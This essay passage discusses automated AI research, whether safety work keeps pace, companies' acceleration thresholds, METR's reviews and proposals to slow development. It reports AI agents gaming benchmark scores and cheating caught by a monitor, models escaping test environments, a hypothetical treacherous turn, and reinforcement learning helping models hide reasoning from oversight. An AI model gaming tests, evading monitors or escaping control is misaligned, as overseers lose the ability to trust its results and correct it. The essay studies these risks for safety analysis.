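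One way to make such a mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose ten studies indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on one theory of why models behave as they do, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that would make every study miss the fault. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI model also share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes more often.

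### Automating safety research

All of this assumes that safety research stays slow while other AI research speeds up. But AI can do safety research too, and has already done some well.

In April 2026, Anthropic published Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a test of whether AI agents could make progress on an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. The aim is for the strong model to do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

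share of the gap recovered = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, at a total cost of about $18,000.

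The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly searching for whatever scored well on that particular test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another promising one failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

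The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, for example, they found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they hardly needed the weak model's labels. Wen and colleagues had designed the tests to resist such tricks but did not predict any that the agents found. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents did better when people gave each one a different direction to explore.

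Chen and colleagues went further in August. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods reduced all ten, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, after about six hours on average. But the people had no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, none of which produced a winning method. The winning methods may have made models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell after all ten methods, and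 by 9.5 to 12 percentage points after five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it seems unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

After Sonnet 5 had worked on the early version of Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an alignment test covering all ten problems. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. If results like this hold up, faster AI research could speed up the correction of known faults, and a misaligned model's successor could be better aligned than the model itself.

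### Scores and judgements

These agents had a score to improve. Someone who wants a model to deceive less can measure deception on a set of test questions, try a new training method and measure again. Capabilities research nearly always works this way, which is one reason AI is good at it.

To decide whether to trust a powerful system, developers need to know whether it would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it that chance to find out. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Experts often disagree about these judgements, so there is no reliable answer to train an AI on.

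Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes this worse. If people reward research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will mostly be the ones people don't notice. Science has generally recovered from bad judgements because later experiments exposed them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments showed otherwise. If people wrongly judge a very capable system to be aligned, they could discover the mistake only when the system causes a catastrophe.

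There are two main ideas for getting reliable judgements from AI. Developers could train it on questions whose answers people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to similar but harder questions. This is hard to verify without already being able to judge the harder questions. Developers could also break a hard question into parts that people can judge, for example by having two AI systems argue about where an answer goes wrong, though experts may still disagree about some of the parts.

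A small amount of slow work could therefore hold back safety research as a whole. Suppose AI speeds up capability research tenfold, along with the four-fifths of safety research that it can score, while the remaining fifth continues at its old speed. By Amdahl's law, safety research as a whole becomes only about 3.6 times as fast. Nobody knows the real proportions, and safety may not need to keep pace with capabilities. But Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some failures might appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many long runs to study them.

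### Would the lessons carry over?

Models have cheated on tests and agents have escaped from test environments while they were still too weak to do lasting damage. Bowkis and colleagues note that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Adamczewski expected clumsy failures like these under gradual progress. In the classical picture, by contrast, a misaligned system behaves well until the treacherous turn, so developers have nothing to learn from beforehand. Since people have had warnings, the question for premise 4 is whether what they learn from weak systems will still apply to strong ones.

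Experiments on automated safety research have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on larger models, but Wen and colleagues' method gave no clear benefit at production scale. Neither experiment involved a system generally more capable than people. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark worries today's alignment techniques "may break under recursive self-improvement" as systems become much smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic.

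Correcting the faults that people can detect might also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, and its developers' tests can detect 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the model will pass every test but keep the other ten. It will be safer than before, but its test results will provide little evidence about the tendencies that remain. These might be harmless in a weak model and dangerous in a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues point out that automated researchers can't work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

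Lessons are more likely to carry over when each model is only slightly more capable than the last. This is the hope behind the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which each generation helps to check the next. The size of each step therefore matters, as well as how many months people have. At ten times today's pace, a company whose tests take three months can check four generations in a year, each 30 months of progress beyond the last. If its tests take nine days, it can check about forty, each three months of progress beyond the last. But the company would also have to produce a new model every nine days, which may be impossible if training still takes months. People would also have to judge the results of each test in time to act on them.

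## Could the acceleration be seen coming and slowed?

In the classical argument, a single program might rewrite itself within days, before anyone could object. Automated AI research depends on decisions that take longer. A company has to buy chips, hand more of the work to AI, and use each new model to build the next. People could refuse at any of these steps. The newer argument therefore needs a seventh premise, that nobody slows the process in time. This premise is false if people notice the acceleration early enough and are willing and able to act.

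### What the companies' thresholds measure

Leading developers publish safety policies that specify when automated research would call for extra precautions. Anthropic's policy has a threshold that can be reached in two ways, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. The doubling counts only if Anthropic observes or expects it, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

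The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with what the researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI then has to tighten its security. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI is then supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

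A halt is a strong response, but the speed test could trigger it very late. If research ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI declared the level reached, the company would already have made 15 months of progress at the old rate.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. AI reaches the acceleration level if it speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the automation level if it can, at a similar cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI. The company then aims to protect the model better against theft and to show that the risks are acceptable before using it internally on a large scale.

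Once its own threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic alignment tests, and reports that outsiders review. Its policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's own plans would make its research easier to oversee but would not necessarily slow it.

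### METR's reviews and Cotra's judgement

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could do all of it.

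METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, although the report had not made a good case for that conclusion. METR relied mostly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

Anthropic updated its threshold before publishing its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger does. Brinsa reports that METR also thought it would have been more informative to publicly describe the acceleration as "roughly two" than as less than two. Still, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic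 had not crossed the threshold in July.

Cotra went further on 6 November, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She relied on the public version of METR's report, which estimated that progress had doubled.

Her conclusion depends on the baseline. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would expect without such help. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points a year on average, but by 13 a year during their best long stretch. A new pace of 20 points a year would be twice the average but only about 1.5 times the best. METR's baseline included a relatively slow period before late 2025, so a doubling by its measure may not be a doubling by Anthropic's.

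Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but for a different reason. In a filing for its planned share sale, it said it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. In the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic didn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

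### Would the warning come early enough?

Anthropic's filings also show that a company can miss an acceleration. In October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

Test scores are late evidence of acceleration because the research behind a model takes place before anyone can test it. If a model's scores appear six months after research speeds up tenfold, the company has already made as much progress as it used to make in five years.

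Well-informed outsiders missed the acceleration too. According to Mowshowitz, who thinks the companies had been giving plenty of warning, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Better tests would help, but the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

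Changes in how a company works could give an earlier warning. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Alan Chan, Padarath and three colleagues proposed such indicators. The indicators include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. They also recommended tracking whether AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether oversight keeps pace.

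No single indicator would be enough. The capital share would rise if AI replaced researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments. If researchers also spent much less time writing code and planning experiments, automation would be the more likely explanation. Incident counts are harder to interpret, since they could fall because the systems behaved better or because people noticed fewer of the incidents.

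Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report such indicators to governments and independent auditors. The reports could also explain how a company decides to use an AI system more widely in its own research, and who oversees that system when it influences important decisions. Governments could go further by requiring outside tests before internal use, or by placing inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks.

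### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request is modest, since a government could develop the tools without deciding to use them. The tools would be hard to build during an intelligence explosion, so starting early makes sense even for people who doubt that one will happen.

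Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

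This rule would slow fast research much more than slow research. With a 90-day wait, a company that takes a year to develop each model would need about 15 months, while a company that takes one month would need four. The wait would also set a minimum length for each round of improvement, and Ord showed that such a minimum would keep progress finite. It would also give safety teams roughly enough time for the three-month test considered earlier.

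But the rule would not limit how much each model improves on the last. The older model could keep doing research during the wait, so the next improvement might be larger. The rule also depends on what counts as "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, unless regulators measured the total gain since the last wait.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The proposal addresses the size of each increase in ability as well as its timing, but it requires a reliable measure of ability.

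Following a suggestion from Pachocki, they propose measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If that chance rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity can track improvement beyond the human level, which a test with a maximum score might not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. More reinforcement learning could weaken oversight, since it can help models control what their written reasoning reveals. Kaplan works for a competitor,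 but he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to block the idea.

Chan and colleagues suggest several controls that don't depend on one score. Governments could require good monitoring before a company expands its automated research, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research at a data centre. They could also require companies to run some systems on isolated networks, and support safety research with tax incentives or grants of compute. Because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, Chan and colleagues recommend preparing these measures in advance and activating them if the evidence justifies it.

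Timing is a problem for proposed legislation. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In Chan and colleagues' worked example, fully automated research becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. It has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy proposal on the pace of research. According to 杨's report for the Chinese news site DoNews, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even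 if that became possible.

At the end of November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause should reduce misuse by customers, but it doesn't by itself slow research inside the company. If Anthropic keeps using new models internally, the loop can continue while outsiders see less of it.

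### Competition, antitrust law and secrecy

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. If a three-month wait stopped its progress completely, a four-month lead over its nearest rival would shrink to one month, and a one-month lead would become a two-month lag. The real loss would be smaller, because research could continue with the older model. But a company could face the same choice with every new model, which is a good reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too.

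American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. An agreement to limit research would be much harder to check, since an outsider would need to know what a data centre's chips were doing as well as where they were. Until governments can verify such an agreement, each side has reason to suspect the other of continuing in secret.

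In the United States, companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to wait should largely avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

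Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a slowdown is needed, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. METR also did not request or receive access to test the unreleased models itself. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator who would keep them confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

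### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, who started out as a biologist looking for better treatments for disease, opposes a pause partly for this reason. Suppose AI would eventually help cure a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. If a three-month wait delayed the cure by three months, about 150,000 more people would die. The delay might be shorter if clinical trials or factories, rather than AI, were holding up the cure, but repeated waits could add up.

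Whether the wait is worth its drawbacks depends on how much it reduces the risk. Three months could be very valuable if a safety team used them to find and correct a dangerous fault, but if nobody ran better tests, the wait would mostly postpone the same danger. Amodei's waiting period is therefore easier to defend if companies must use it for specific checks and someone outside the company has the authority to extend it when a model fails them.

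Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse that authority by using a badly designed law to slow every company except one it favours. The favoured company might then gain a lead that makes a seizure of power easier. Clear criteria, independent auditors and the right to challenge a decision in court would make this abuse harder, though each could also delay action to stop a dangerous project.
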